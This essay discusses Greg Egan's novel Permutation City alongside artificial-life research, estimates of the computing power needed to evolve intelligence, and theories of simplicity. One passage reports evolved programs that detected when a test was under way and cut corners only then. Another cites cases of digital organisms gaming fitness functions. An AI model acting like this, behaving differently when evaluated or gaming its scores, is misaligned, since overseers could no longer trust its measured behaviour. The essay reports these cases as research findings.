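There are far too many possible rules for people to search by eye. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use an AI model that can compare images with written descriptions. A researcher describes a target, and the search adjusts the simulation until the model rates its video as a good match. The method can also look for simulations that keep producing new kinds of image. It has found previously unseen patterns in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking. It has also found cellular automata that keep producing novelty, like Conway's Game of Life. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, the 2025 follow-up, also uses the AI model to steer the search towards new targets as the simulation changes.

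*TerraLingua* (2026) objects that prompting AI models for novelty builds in an agenda, when the novelty ought to come from the system itself. A pattern can also look new without being better at surviving. These searches are good at finding promising physics, which Lambert had to do by hand, but they don't replace natural selection inside a world.

### Why evolution stalls

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptations with no built-in limit on their variety or complexity. This is roughly the definition in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), which notes that researchers haven't agreed on one. *TerraLingua* gives one reason for the disagreement. Most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system would produce things nobody had thought to measure.

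Most artificial systems adapt quickly at first and then stagnate, according to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026). An experiment by another Google team, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), shows some of the reasons. The team started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 regions and gave each region a formula to calculate. A program that calculated its region's formula correctly was more likely to interact with another program, but it still needed its own way to copy itself.

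The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved formulas fell, because these programs had no room to calculate anything. Later replicators used only a few bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved formulas rose again.

Progress also stalled when the regions were completely cut off from each other. Their programs solved only the simplest formulas, those without squares or higher powers. When 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, programs that had solved an easy formula could spread and become the starting point for a harder one. Too much mixing also hurt. Giving a single formula the whole population, 32 times as many programs, didn't make up for the lack of easier formulas to build on. Even the best arrangement had a limit, which Cicala and colleagues put down partly to the programs' length.

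Real systems produce their first adaptations easily but have trouble producing them indefinitely. In the novel, the first adaptation is the hard part. Autoverse enthusiasts spend sixteen years looking for one before Deluca gets it in the mutose experiment. Once Durham has enough computing power, evolution on Planet Lambert continues for three billion years.

Egan could reasonably answer that a planet has oceans, islands and deserts, which could separate populations and bring them back together as Cicala and colleagues did with their regions, and that Autoverse molecules have no 32-byte limit. But more space doesn't guarantee better evolution. When Horiguchi and Sayama enlarged their grid, the biggest patches took over in some runs, partly because a cell picked at random is more likely to belong to a large patch. The Autoverse doesn't pick cells at random, but a planet-sized run could still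 reveal flaws that nobody would notice in a dish.

### What would it cost to evolve intelligence?

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They counted only nervous systems, since an engineer wouldn't have to evolve the chemistry of cells again. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. They raised this to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for other animals.

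Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the required computing speed by 10<sup>9</sup>. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, which brings the total to 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second for a year. The most detailed models need up to about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second for each neuron, which raises the total to 10<sup>44</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The lower figure is hard to reproduce, because the least demanding models they mention lower the total by a factor of 1,000 at most, to 10<sup>34</sup>.

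Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer they knew of, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. El Capitan, the American machine that became the fastest in 2024, runs at about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A data centre with a million AI chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> less precise operations per second, would reach 10<sup>21</sup>. That data centre would have to run for ten billion years to meet even the lowest estimate.

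Engineers might do much better than nature. They could select directly for reasoning, for instance, and avoid mutations known to be lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say such improvements might cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of ten orders of magnitude would bring their lowest estimate within reach of that data centre.

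The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. On Planet Lambert, that is nearly all of the computation, since the computer has to update every cell of rock, sea and air. Shulman and Bostrom think intelligence would probably evolve more efficiently in a simplified world designed to reward reasoning. The inhabitants of such a world would have much less physics to discover, which would be a drawback for Durham's purposes.

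Even with enough computing power, intelligent life might not evolve. Human evolution doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it arose on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone able to wonder how easily it evolves would live on such a planet. Deluca is therefore right to tell Durham that she couldn't guarantee intelligent life even in a billion runs.

The Lambertians would be better evidence than we are of how often intelligence evolves. The Elysians would have been there to check the planet whether or not anyone had evolved on it, so finding intelligent life on their only attempt would suggest that intelligence isn't extremely rare, at least in worlds like that one.

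### How far do experimenters control what evolves?

An experimenter chooses the rule, the starting state and the mutation rate, and may also choose a fitness function to score how well each organism does what the experimenter wants. The results can still be surprising. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results. In some, organisms scored well without doing what the researchers had intended. In others, they exploited unknown bugs, found solutions the researchers had thought impossible, or evolved the same solutions as living things. Lehman and colleagues chose these cases from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such surprises occur in many kinds of system, but not how often.

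Cicala and colleagues had a surprise of this kind. They tested programs on calculating a formula and penalised them for taking too many steps, but didn't count the steps programs used to copy themselves. The researchers used one of the processor's storage slots to supply a number for the formula. The slot usually held a nonzero number during the test and always held zero when programs met, so it unintentionally indicated whether a test was under way. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked the slot and stopped early only when it wasn't zero. These programs saved steps during the test and still copied themselves as before.

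Without a fitness function, an experimenter has even less control over what evolves. Ray wanted this because he held that synthetic life should evolve things its creator hadn't designed or foreseen. But he worried that self-copying programs written for real computers could evolve into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He therefore confined his to a simulated machine, so that they were only data to the real computer and no more dangerous than a text file.

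Farnell calls artificial life of this sort largely uncontrollable, but this confuses unpredictability with a lack of control. Ray couldn't predict which parasites would evolve in Tierra, but he could stop the program, change its settings or delete everything in it. For most of their history, the Elysians have the same power over the Autoverse.

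## What are the Lambertians, and how do they decide what is true?

When Durham wakes Deluca in chapter 23, 690 million species descended from *A. hydrophila* are living on Planet Lambert. The Elysians have a record of every mutation, so they can trace any of these species back to her design. Three billion years have passed on the planet and seven thousand in Elysium, so the Autoverse has run about 430,000 times faster on average, or about fifty years for every hour in Elysium. The Elysians have recently slowed it down because the Lambertians' science was changing too fast to follow.

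### Bodies, brains and teams

A Lambertian is a black flying creature, no bigger than a wasp, with four legs and one pair of wings. It has no mouth and instead puts food into a cavity under its wings, where sticky bristles hold and digest it in the open air. There is only one sex. Any two Lambertians can inject their DNA, one after the other, into certain plant cells, which then develop into something like an egg. The plant feeds the embryo without being harmed, and the young scatter its seeds after hatching.

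Durham says the Lambertians' nervous system is about ten times as complex as a human's. Their nerve cells are about the same size as ours, but each fibre contains thousands of long conducting molecules, so it can carry many signals at once. Proteins pass these signals on to the next cell. Each protein has three parts, and each part comes in fourteen versions, which gives 2,744 kinds. Each kind fits only its own receptor, much as an antibody fits its target, so a single junction between two cells has a separate channel for each kind.

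Lambertian communities have no queens, workers or drones. The young hatch at the edge of one community's territory and usually travel hundreds of kilometres to live in another. There they join a team and learn a speciality, such as herding mites for food, fighting off predators or modelling the formation of planets. They have no fire, wheels or metal. Disease and predators still kill many of them, but food is plentiful. Early in their history, they worked out why their population rose and fell, and learned to stabilise it.

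Egan writes in chapter 28 that individual Lambertians are fully conscious and that their groups don't form communal minds. This doesn't support Farnell's reading of them as a hive that erases the division between individual and community. Lambertians use sounds, movements and scents to tell each other about their intentions, their past and the lives of others. They know they will die, though they show no clear sign of grief or pain.

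An individual Lambertian, however, can't invent or test a complex theory by itself, or even think through its consequences. It knows a theory the way a singer knows a choral work when they can sing any of the parts but need other singers to perform the whole piece.

### How a dance works

The Lambertians' ancestors were born with a few kinds of numerical model, such as maps of food sources and ways to predict what a predator would do. Their descendants can invent new kinds. A team of Lambertians can state and judge a mathematical model of its mite population by dancing, and Repetto says this is as easy for them as understanding a simple sentence is for a person.

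1. A team begins a flight pattern that states a theory. The pattern also carries out the theory's mathematics, so watching it is more like receiving a working computer model than reading a paper.
2. Part of the dancers' nervous system responds to how simple the theory is. If the theory satisfies it, the pattern holds. If not, the dancers drift out of step and the pattern breaks up. They don't vote on the theory, and it is almost physically impossible for them to keep dancing one that offends this sense.
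3. Other teams copy a pattern that looks valid, which tests the theory again.
4. A team that keeps the pattern going for long enough memorises it. Messengers can then take it to distant communities.

A weak theory breaks up before anyone can memorise it, so it never travels far. In chapter 26, Repetto shows Deluca how long various dances about the inner structure of atoms have lasted over the past five years. A few last slightly longer after each revision, which suggests that a team can improve a weak idea at home, but none lasts long enough for messengers to learn. A successful theory can spread across the planet in months.

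### From the planets to gravity

Repetto also shows Deluca recordings of a scientific discovery. In the first, a team of astronomers who know how the planets move across the sky tests a model in which Planet Lambert stands still and everything else circles it, and the swarm drifts apart. In the second, from a few years later, the model puts the sun at the centre, and the pattern holds. The dancers don't simply fly along the planets' orbits, and Deluca can't work out how the dance corresponds to the model, even with a translation running beside the recording.

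Deluca assumes the second dance is the Lambertians' equivalent of Copernicus's theory and asks how long they took to reach Newton's. Zemansky replies that this dance was the equivalent of Newton's. It already included gravity and the laws of motion, because the Lambertians could never have described the shapes of the orbits without giving a reason for them. It was their first successful theory of astronomy, and teams all over the planet had spent about a decade on it. Human astronomers took 144 years to get from Copernicus's book of 1543 to Newton's of 1687.

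A planet-centred model can be made to fit the observations fairly well by adding circles that turn on other circles. But each circle needs its own size, speed and starting position. Newton's theory links some of these numbers. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as it very nearly does in the Autoverse, then the time a planet takes to go round the sun, T, depends on its average distance, r:

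T² ∝ r³

A planet four times as far from the sun therefore takes eight times as long to orbit it, since 8² and 4³ are both 64. In the planet-centred model, a planet's distance and its orbital period are unrelated. Egan never says exactly how the Lambertians judge simplicity, but they seem to prefer theories that need fewer separate assumptions.

The Lambertians have made similar progress in chemistry, mostly by observing nature, with very few experiments. They have calculated the melting and boiling points of most of the elements without purifying any of them. By chapter 26, they have answered some of the large questions about their world and are stuck on others.

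| Question | The Lambertians' answer |
|---|---|
| Why do the planets move as they do? | Gravity and the laws of motion |
| What is matter made of? | Thirty-two kinds of atom, a theory they have accepted for three hundred years |
| Why are there so many species? | Mutation and natural selection, probably acting on a large molecule that serves as a gene |
| How did the planets form? | From a cloud of gas and dust |
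| How did life begin? | None yet, because the question is still too hard |
| Why do the atoms have the properties they do? | Several ideas, none of which lasts long in a dance |
| Why did the cloud contain those amounts of each atom? | None yet |

### Why there are no myths

Deluca finds it hard to believe that nothing came before gravity and asks about sun gods and stacks of turtles, but Zemansky tells her there were none. The Lambertians' first language grew out of things they could observe and model, such as the relations between species. While they couldn't understand the origin of the world, they didn't try to explain it. Believing a vague, untestable story would have been like hallucinating and would have left them unable to function.

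The dance explains only part of this. A story about a sun god's chariot doesn't predict where the sun will be tomorrow, so a team would have nothing to calculate. But individuals have an ordinary language that can express most of what humans talked about before they had writing, including intentions and past events. That should be enough for a creation myth, so if the Lambertians never told one, they must not have been inclined to.

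Durham says that creators are also a "non-subject" for the Lambertians. They have never considered the idea, so they haven't rejected it as atheists would. Durham expects them to think of it after struggling with the cloud for a few more decades. Deluca is less sure, because they don't habitually turn to a creator when a question gets difficult.

Human speculation has sometimes helped science. The ancient Greeks proposed atoms long before anyone could test for them, though Deluca points out that they didn't come up with quantum mechanics. The Lambertians discovered atoms without a tradition of untestable ideas, but they may find it harder to think of a cellular automaton. Deluca notes that people pictured the universe as clockwork only after building clocks, and as a computation only after building computers. She concedes that the Lambertians reached Newton's physics without clocks.

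### The problem of the cloud

The theory of thirty-two atoms explains everything the Lambertians can observe in their surroundings. Autoverse atoms have no smaller parts, and they bounce off each other at any energy. Lambertians normally revise a theory only when it fails to explain a new observation, so Deluca can't see why dozens of teams have begun looking for a deeper explanation.

Repetto explains that the trouble comes from the primordial cloud. The Lambertians can work out what it contained, but not why. For three hundred years they have accepted the properties of the atoms without an explanation, yet they can't do the same for the amounts of each atom in the cloud. Repetto has trouble translating their reasons exactly. One possible reason is that the atoms' properties form a regular pattern, like our periodic table, while the amounts look arbitrary. The teams hope a deeper theory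 of the atoms will also explain the amounts.

Physicists on Earth can explain the amounts of different elements in our universe. The Big Bang produced almost all the hydrogen and most of the helium, and stars made most of the rest. The Autoverse has no fusion and had no Big Bang, and its space is flat and isn't expanding. Someone who fully understood the cell rule could explain the atoms, but not how many of each the cloud contained, because Deluca chose those amounts.

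### Does the method find the truth?

The dance is good at removing errors. A theory has to satisfy one team after another, and nobody can keep a bad one alive through loyalty or stubbornness. If each team accepted one in five bad theories and four teams judged independently, only one bad theory in 625 would get past them all. But the Lambertians' judgments aren't independent, because they are born with much of their behaviour, the genes behind it vary little, and they share the same sense of simplicity. If a theory's flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, the theory will get past the fourth team as easily as the first.

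In chapter 26, Deluca warns that the Lambertians might miss the idea of a cellular automaton and find a theory that explains both the atoms and the cloud but is far from the truth. After an awkward silence, Durham admits this is possible.

The Lambertians have a theory that their planets formed from a collapsing cloud. In chapter 24, Durham mentions that this collapse never happened in the Autoverse, which started with planets already formed, as calculated by a planet-formation program. The Lambertians' theory comes very close to the conditions in that program. It is an excellent reconstruction of Deluca's design, but it describes about two billion years of history that never took place.

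People often trust simple theories too, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. Elegance means having few, concise principles, while parsimony means assuming few kinds of thing. Gaining one often means giving up some of the other. Astronomers who assumed that an unseen planet, Neptune, was disturbing the orbits of the others gave up some parsimony to keep the laws of motion simple. The Lambertians made a similar trade when they accepted thirty-two kinds of atom they couldn't see, so they seem to value elegance more than parsimony.

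Finding a theory beautiful is no evidence that it is true, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham’s razor* points out. There is a better case for simplicity as a guide to prediction. A complicated theory can fit every quirk of the existing data and then fail on new data. Statisticians often measure complexity by the number of adjustable parameters, k, which are the numbers a theory leaves open for the data to settle. Two common scores start with log L, the logarithm of the probability that a theory, with its parameters set as well as possible, gives to the data. They then subtract a penalty for complexity. For n observations:

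Akaike score = log L − k

Bayesian score = log L − ½ k log n

The higher score wins. Suppose there are 100 observations and two theories, one with two parameters and one with five.

| | Simpler theory | More complex theory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, k | 2 | 5 |
| Fit, log L | −150 | −146 |
| Akaike score | −152 | −151 |
| Bayesian score | −154.6 | −157.5 |

The Akaike score favours the complex theory and the Bayesian score favours the simple one. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober see no conflict here, because the two scores may serve different aims. The Akaike score is meant to pick out the theory that will predict best, and the Bayesian score the one most likely to be true. The Lambertians' inborn sense must also strike some balance between simplicity and fit. Evolution would have set that balance for useful predictions, because a team with a bad model of predators may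 get eaten, while being wrong about the primordial cloud has never killed a Lambertian.

Still, their sense of simplicity also led them to gravity and atoms, which had little to do with survival. The American philosopher Charles Peirce hoped that human minds had a similar gift. In *A Neglected Argument Fragments* (1908), he explains that he had long taken the simplest hypothesis to mean the logically simplest, but came to prefer the one that is "facile, natural, and satisfying to the human mind". This is close to how the Lambertians' dances work. But different species may find different hypotheses natural.

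Repetto and Deluca disagree over this point. Repetto says that the Autoverse rule is the simplest explanation of the thirty-two atoms by almost any criterion, and Deluca answers, "Simplest to us." The mathematician Henri Poincaré made much the same complaint about people, in a remark included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, saying that everyone calls simple whatever their habits make easy to understand. A partial reply comes from information theory, where the choice of language matters less for some measures of simplicity as the amount of data grows. But the cloud's composition is a short list of numbers, so the choice could matter a good deal.

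Repetto has tried to settle the question by experiment. He wrote several cellular automaton theories in what he hoped was Lambertian form and tested them on models of the relevant parts of the Lambertian nervous system, which he kept too incomplete to be conscious. Every theory failed, but he calls the result inconclusive because he may have phrased the theories badly or missed some subtlety in the nervous system. It is still the only direct evidence anyone has, and it suggests that the Lambertians may be unable to accept the truth about their own physics.

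Even if the Lambertians judged simplicity perfectly, they might still accept a false explanation of the cloud. The Autoverse rule doesn't determine the proportions of the thirty-two atoms, which leaves thirty-one adjustable numbers, since the proportions must add up to 100 per cent. A false theory that predicted them all would have a large advantage on either score, however complicated its equations were. The Lambertians eventually adopt such a theory. In chapter 32, Deluca finds its equations far more complex than the Autoverse rule, but they account for both the atoms and the cloud.

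The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar conflict in research on chimpanzees, which avoid reaching for food where an experimenter would see or hear them. The chimpanzees may understand what the experimenter perceives, or they may have learned separate rules about how experimenters behave. Supporters of either explanation can claim it is simpler, because the first covers many experiments with one more sophisticated ability, while the second needs only simple abilities but a different rule for each case.

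Sober argues that no general principle makes simple theories more likely to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a preference for them is reasonable only where particular facts about the subject support it. In most of Lambertian science they do, because one short rule governs every atom on the planet and there are simple laws to find. But no law produced the cloud's composition. The Lambertians are looking for a physical cause that doesn't exist, and they couldn't have learned this from their earlier successes.

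## How do the creators lose control of the Autoverse?

The Elysians lose control of the Autoverse gradually, as one power after another stops working. Several fail before any Lambertian has heard of Elysium. The table lists these powers in the order they fail.

| Kind of control | What the Elysians can do | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the cloud and the first organism | Evolution determines the rest |
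| Halting | Run the Autoverse faster | They can't freeze it or slow it below its present speed |
| Editing | Send objects in through the border | They can't change a single cell inside |
| Being believed | Put their theory to a team of Lambertians | The team rejects it |
| Observation | Watch anything on the planet | The viewing software stops during the collapse |

The creators lose control over the design of Autoverse life at the launch, and nobody minds. In chapter 28, Deluca learns that a few of her biochemical tricks have survived three billion years of evolution. Her design choices had a great deal of influence but gave her very little control. A different shape for one enzyme in *A. hydrophila* might have changed every later species, but she couldn't have known how.

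### The failed shutdown

Durham, Repetto and Zemansky lead Elysium's Contact Group. The group may approach the Lambertians only after the Lambertians have thought of a creator for themselves, and it seems content to wait. After five days of study, Deluca suspects they never will. She phones Durham and asks why he really woke her.

Durham needs Deluca's share of Elysium's hardware to reach the Autoverse unobserved. The cube of computers that runs Elysium consists of twenty-four pyramids. Eighteen belong to the founders, including Deluca, and six are public. The Autoverse takes up five of the public ones, and Deluca's pyramid, almost unused for seven thousand years, lies next to it. Anyone can see what passes through the hub, the official route into the Autoverse, but nobody can see what Durham does inside a private pyramid.

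Durham has the authority to set the Autoverse's speed and to freeze it temporarily if events there move too fast to follow. He has tried to freeze it and failed, because his instructions have no effect below a certain speed. He doubts that a bug in the control program has shown up after all this time. That leaves damaged processors or, worse, a change in the TVC rules, the laws that govern every processor in Elysium. He has repeated the experiments he used to check those rules at the launch, and they still work wherever he has tried them. But he can't get the Autoverse's own processors to test themselves.

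Durham suspects that the Lambertians' search for their origins is already distorting the TVC rules, though it is unclear how a theory could do that. He had thought he was safe from any rival explanation. He tells Deluca that he chose the Autoverse partly because nothing inside it explains where its elements came from. He reasoned that any intelligent life that evolved there could make sense of itself only "on our terms". The Lambertians are now looking for a new theory because that explanation is missing.

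Deluca suggests several ways out:

- **Tell the other Elysians.** Somebody might find a solution. Durham fears that the more people know, the worse the problem may become.
- **Leave the Lambertians alone.** If the Elysians stopped watching and gave up on contact, the two explanations might never clash. Durham answers that they are clashing already, or he would be able to freeze the Autoverse.
- **Start again without the Autoverse.** Durham agrees that this may be necessary, but a new launch would depend on the same rules he no longer trusts.

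Durham's answer to the second suggestion is weak. The failed freeze shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that leaving the Lambertians alone would make no difference. He never tries leaving them alone, and instead wants to enter the Autoverse and convince the Lambertians that the Elysians created them before they find another explanation.

### One red atom

The four conspirators meet in Deluca's apartment in chapter 30. Durham has persuaded thirty-seven Autoverse scholars to busy themselves elsewhere. As a precaution, the four move the programs that run their minds to Durham's pyramid, on the far side of the hub. They don't warn the six other founders whose pyramids border the Autoverse.

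Deluca types the ninety-nine-digit code that unlocks her territory. Durham reprograms the processors along its edge, and they grow wires across a thin layer of empty cells to the processors of the Autoverse. He has considered the possibility of a counterattack. As long as the TVC rules held, each side would destroy the other's weapons as fast as they grew, and neither could win. But there is no counterattack, and the wires leave working data links behind them. Repetto points out that the Lambertians "don't even know that this level exists", and Durham jokes in reply that they may have guardian angels.

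Durham sends a command to stop the Autoverse's clock and another to slow it down, but neither has any effect. He then speeds it up by 50 per cent and brings it back in small steps to its original speed, but he can't slow it any further.

Zemansky suggests thinking about this from the Autoverse's side. If 100 years pass on Planet Lambert for every year in Elysium, Durham can raise the figure to 150 and bring it back to 100, but he can't lower it to 99. Measured by Lambertian clocks, Elysium runs at a hundredth of the planet's speed, and slowing the planet would make Elysium run faster. Freezing the planet would let Elysium run forever between one tick of the Autoverse and the next. Zemansky says it is as if the Autoverse had only a limited amount of computing power available for Elysium. She means that neither world is now the fixed standard for measuring the other, not that Elysium has become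 a program inside the Autoverse. Durham replies that the Elysians still have an advantage, because they know far more about both worlds than the Lambertians do.

He next tries to edit the Autoverse. He zooms in on a point in the air above a meadow until he can see the empty space between molecules, then orders a processor to put one red atom there, but the space stays empty. Deluca used to do far more than this with her gloves. The cell rule doesn't allow atoms to appear from nowhere, but it used to be a few lines of a program that people outside could interrupt whenever they liked, and they no longer can.

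### In through the border

Durham turns next to the open border that Deluca left around the Autoverse. A thin layer of extra cells lies just outside it, and software fills this layer with faint heat radiation and an occasional atom to imitate the sparse gas between stars. The cell rule doesn't apply in this layer, so atoms can be made there, but the rule applies to them once they drift across the border.

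Durham inserts an order for one red atom among the software's random ones, specifying its position and velocity. The atom appears in the layer and crosses the border. He sends a thousand more after it on the same course. In real interstellar gas, this would be an absurd coincidence, but no cell inside the border has broken the rule. If Deluca had found a way to close the Autoverse without overheating the planet, Durham would have had no way in.

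The success makes Deluca feel worse. She had hoped the Autoverse would shut them out completely, because then Elysium might have been equally safe from the Autoverse.

Durham can now influence the Autoverse, but he still can't edit its cells to place a robot on the planet or move its legs. He has to send his robots by spaceship and steer them with a radio beam from the edge of the Autoverse. The ship's design is already in Elysium's library. Thousands of years earlier, the Elysians had considered posing as aliens from another part of the Autoverse and telling any inhabitants that dust clouds hid billions of other stars. They dropped the plan as immoral before any sentient Lambertians existed, but by then they had designed the ship and rehearsed the landing. In those rehearsals, they could put the ship wherever they liked and control its crew directly.

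The ship, the *Ambassador*, enters the Autoverse 150,000 kilometres above the plane of the planets' orbits. It carries four human-shaped robots, which the party controls from Elysium, and Mouthpiece, a swarm of tiny robots built to dance like Lambertians. During the descent, a display screen cracks and hot gas around the hull cuts off the radio, so the party has to wait in the apartment until the parachutes open.

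After they land, Deluca asks Durham what he will do if the Lambertians want a miracle, and suggests plucking a few leaves. He says he can show them the ship, but she replies that the ship proves nothing. The Lambertians have little reason to believe that the visitors run the Autoverse if the visitors can't break its laws.

Durham can no longer edit the Autoverse, so he has lost his best evidence. The Lambertians would have found it hard to explain away an atom that appeared in mid-air on his command, but they could attribute a spaceship to people from another planet. He has to rely on the primordial cloud, whose composition the Lambertians can't yet explain. Deluca has doubts, but she goes along with him because hundreds of thousands of Elysians may die if he fails, while the Lambertians should survive either way.

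### The message and the reply

Repetto has chosen a team of scientists on an equatorial island because they consider a wider range of ideas than most. Deluca half expects an attack, but the Lambertians don't seem to notice the four robots, which are 180 centimetres tall. The party stops about twenty metres away and sends Mouthpiece ahead.

The robots in Mouthpiece form a flat vertical sheet and weave figure eights around one another to show that they have a message. The Lambertians line up the same way. Repetto can't tell whether they take the robots for real Lambertians. He thinks they instinctively receive and judge a message before wondering about the messenger.

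Durham's message, delivered as a dance, tells the Lambertians that their universe is a cellular automaton, created five billion years ago with the primordial cloud already in place. The cell rule explains the thirty-two kinds of atom, and the act of creation explains the cloud. Durham leaves out that the first two billion years never happened. The Lambertians copy the dance almost perfectly, which shows that they understand the message but not that they accept it.

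The Lambertians then break step and spread out like a rippling carpet. Repetto reads this as a request for the rest of the theory, a description of the universe in which the automaton was created. The request is reasonable, since the message explains the cloud by something outside the Autoverse but doesn't describe what is there. Durham hadn't planned to go that far, but he tells Repetto to give them the TVC rules. Five seconds later, Mouthpiece begins a new dance, and the Lambertians start to fall into step.

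Durham is delighted. He believes the Lambertians will now help sustain Elysium's own laws. Zemansky points out that they haven't accepted anything yet. They have only said that the first part makes no sense by itself, and they may ask about the physics of Earth next. Durham says he is willing to explain everything back to the Big Bang.

The pattern soon falters. The Lambertians form a sphere, with waves running across it from pole to pole like moving circles of latitude. This dance is so rare that the translation software has to search all its old records again. Repetto understands it first and is reluctant to pass on the meaning. The Lambertians say the TVC rules are false because a system that followed them would last forever. They reject the whole message because it leads to this absurdity.

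Durham objects that the Lambertians have had a mathematics of infinity for thousands of years. Repetto replies that they use it only as a step in some calculations. A sum can have infinitely many terms and still give a finite answer, as when ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. The Lambertians accept such sums, but none of their models has an infinite result. The one feature of the TVC universe they can't accept is its endless growth, which Durham sold to his clients as immortality. They don't object in their reply to the idea of a creator.

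Durham wants to go home, study how the Lambertians think about infinity, and return with a better argument. He doesn't get the chance.

### The City comes loose

Deluca has kept a small window in the corner of her vision showing the apartment in Elysium, and through it she sees the City's golden towers sliding past and melting. The party switches back to the apartment in time to watch the buildings, then the parks, then the forest rush inwards to a single point. Durham assures Deluca that the City was only scenery and nobody was running inside it.

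He is wrong, because the stowaways Peer and Kate are hidden in the City's code. In chapter 31, Egan shows the same event from inside the City, which is still standing with its streets intact, but the Elysians have gone. Peer and Kate slow themselves down so that more than a hundred trillion years go by, and nobody comes back. They are no longer immortal, because the City has stopped growing and the hidden computer that runs them can have only a finite number of states.

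The event is therefore a separation, although it looks like a collapse to those in Elysium. An earlier sign of trouble may appear in chapter 27, when the City's software lost track of Peer for twenty-nine days and Kate's tests couldn't find the systems that ran him. Egan never explains the incident.

The Elysians give Durham six hours to pack everyone into a new Garden-of-Eden configuration and launch it. They blame his secret visit for the disaster, but they still trust him more than anyone else to do the job, and software will take over if he fails. One founder, Irene Shaw, arrives with seven hundred million descendants and four planets' worth of surroundings.

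The last founder, Thomas Riemann, doesn't answer. Durham cracks the code to his pyramid, and the software there accepts it but keeps running, much as the Autoverse did. Durham opens a doorway into Riemann's world, where he and Deluca find a man asleep in a garden. They can't wake him or get him out. Any part of him that crosses the threshold disappears, then reappears when they pull him back. Then the house and garden float off into darkness. Deluca thinks this world has held together because it no longer needs Elysium, but Durham doesn't believe her.

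Durham and Deluca miss the launch. Deluca sees the new grid begin to grow inside the old one, with the other Elysians aboard, but Egan doesn't reveal whether the new grid survives. In chapter 28, Durham had worried that a damaged universe might spoil a launch or pass its altered laws on to the new universe.

The map of Elysium now shows a dark patch of dead processors. It has spread from the public pyramids into those of Riemann, Shaw, Sanderson and three other founders, the six neighbours whom Durham's party decided not to warn. Distance from the Autoverse seems to have mattered, although Repetto had suggested it might not.

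The software that watched Planet Lambert has stopped too, so the Elysians can no longer observe the Lambertians. A final summary, which survives in a copy of the library, describes a team of Lambertians that has found a set of equations with thirty-two stable solutions, one for each kind of atom. The equations also predict that at high enough temperatures, matter will appear by itself, in exactly the proportions found in the primordial cloud. They have nothing to do with the cell rule, but the dance has held together and the theory is spreading.

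Deluca asks how the Lambertians will explain four robots in a meadow. Durham guesses they will attribute the robots to aliens from other stars hidden behind dust. The Elysians had once planned to tell the Lambertians this story but had rejected it as immoral.

Egan doesn't say when the new theory first succeeded. The City may have begun to break down because the Lambertians rejected Durham's message or because they had found a better explanation. Either way, the visit can't have started the trouble, because Durham had failed to freeze the Autoverse before it, though the visit may have made things worse.

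There is still time for a second launch, with only two passengers. Durham would rather die, because he has lived twenty-five lives and everything he built is in ruins. Deluca tells him that an Elysian can choose how to feel, so he alters his mind until he wants to go with her. The chapter ends while she is preparing the launch, unsure whether the cheerful man beside her is still Durham.

### Is this a rebellion?

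Farnell reads the ending as a story of hubris, in which the Elysians play God and the beings they have made overthrow them. On this reading, Durham has struck a Faustian bargain with "out of control" artificial life, which becomes a kind of devil and takes its creators' place.

Durham gives this reading some support. He chose a universe with a gap in its physics because he expected that only a creator could fill it. He hides the danger from almost everyone in Elysium, breaks its rule on contact, and sets out to decide what another species should believe about its own origin. He also assumes, without checking how the Lambertians think about infinity, that they will accept an endless universe.

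But the Lambertians don't overthrow anyone. Before the landing, they have never considered the idea of a creator. Afterwards, one team hears a theory about a larger universe and finds it absurd. Nobody tells the team that people live there, or that those people's lives may depend on its answer. The Lambertians don't know they have an opponent. They have no demands or plan, and they gain no power over Elysium that they could choose to use. Farnell calls them one of science fiction's more formidable alien foes, but concedes in a note that their effect is "unintentional".

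It is also misleading to blame life that is "out of control", because Riemann's pyramid and the City both separated even though no artificial life had evolved in either. The pyramid fails to halt as well, and the only person found there is asleep. The City breaks away with two stowaways and a crowd of mindless puppets inside.

Farnell also thinks that the Autoverse's own rules, and the Lambertians' explanations of them, gradually prevail. This fits chapter 30, where the cell rule still holds despite Durham's red atom, but not chapter 32. There, the Lambertians' successful theory replaces the cell rule instead of explaining it, so they override Max Lambert's physics too.

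### Games with a creature

Farnell supports the hubris reading with *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on religion and machines by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Wiener asks whether a creator can play a real game against something he has made. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures. Wiener argues that this contest is a sham if God is all-powerful, but that it is a real conflict, which God might lose, if he is only very powerful.

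Wiener's modern example is a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play checkers. In Wiener's simplified account, such a program scores each legal move by adding up its weighted advantages, such as command of the board, freedom to move and number of pieces. After a series of games, it adjusts the weights to favour the advantages that tended to lead to wins.

A small change in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose one move gains two units of command, while another gains one of command, one of mobility and two of pieces.

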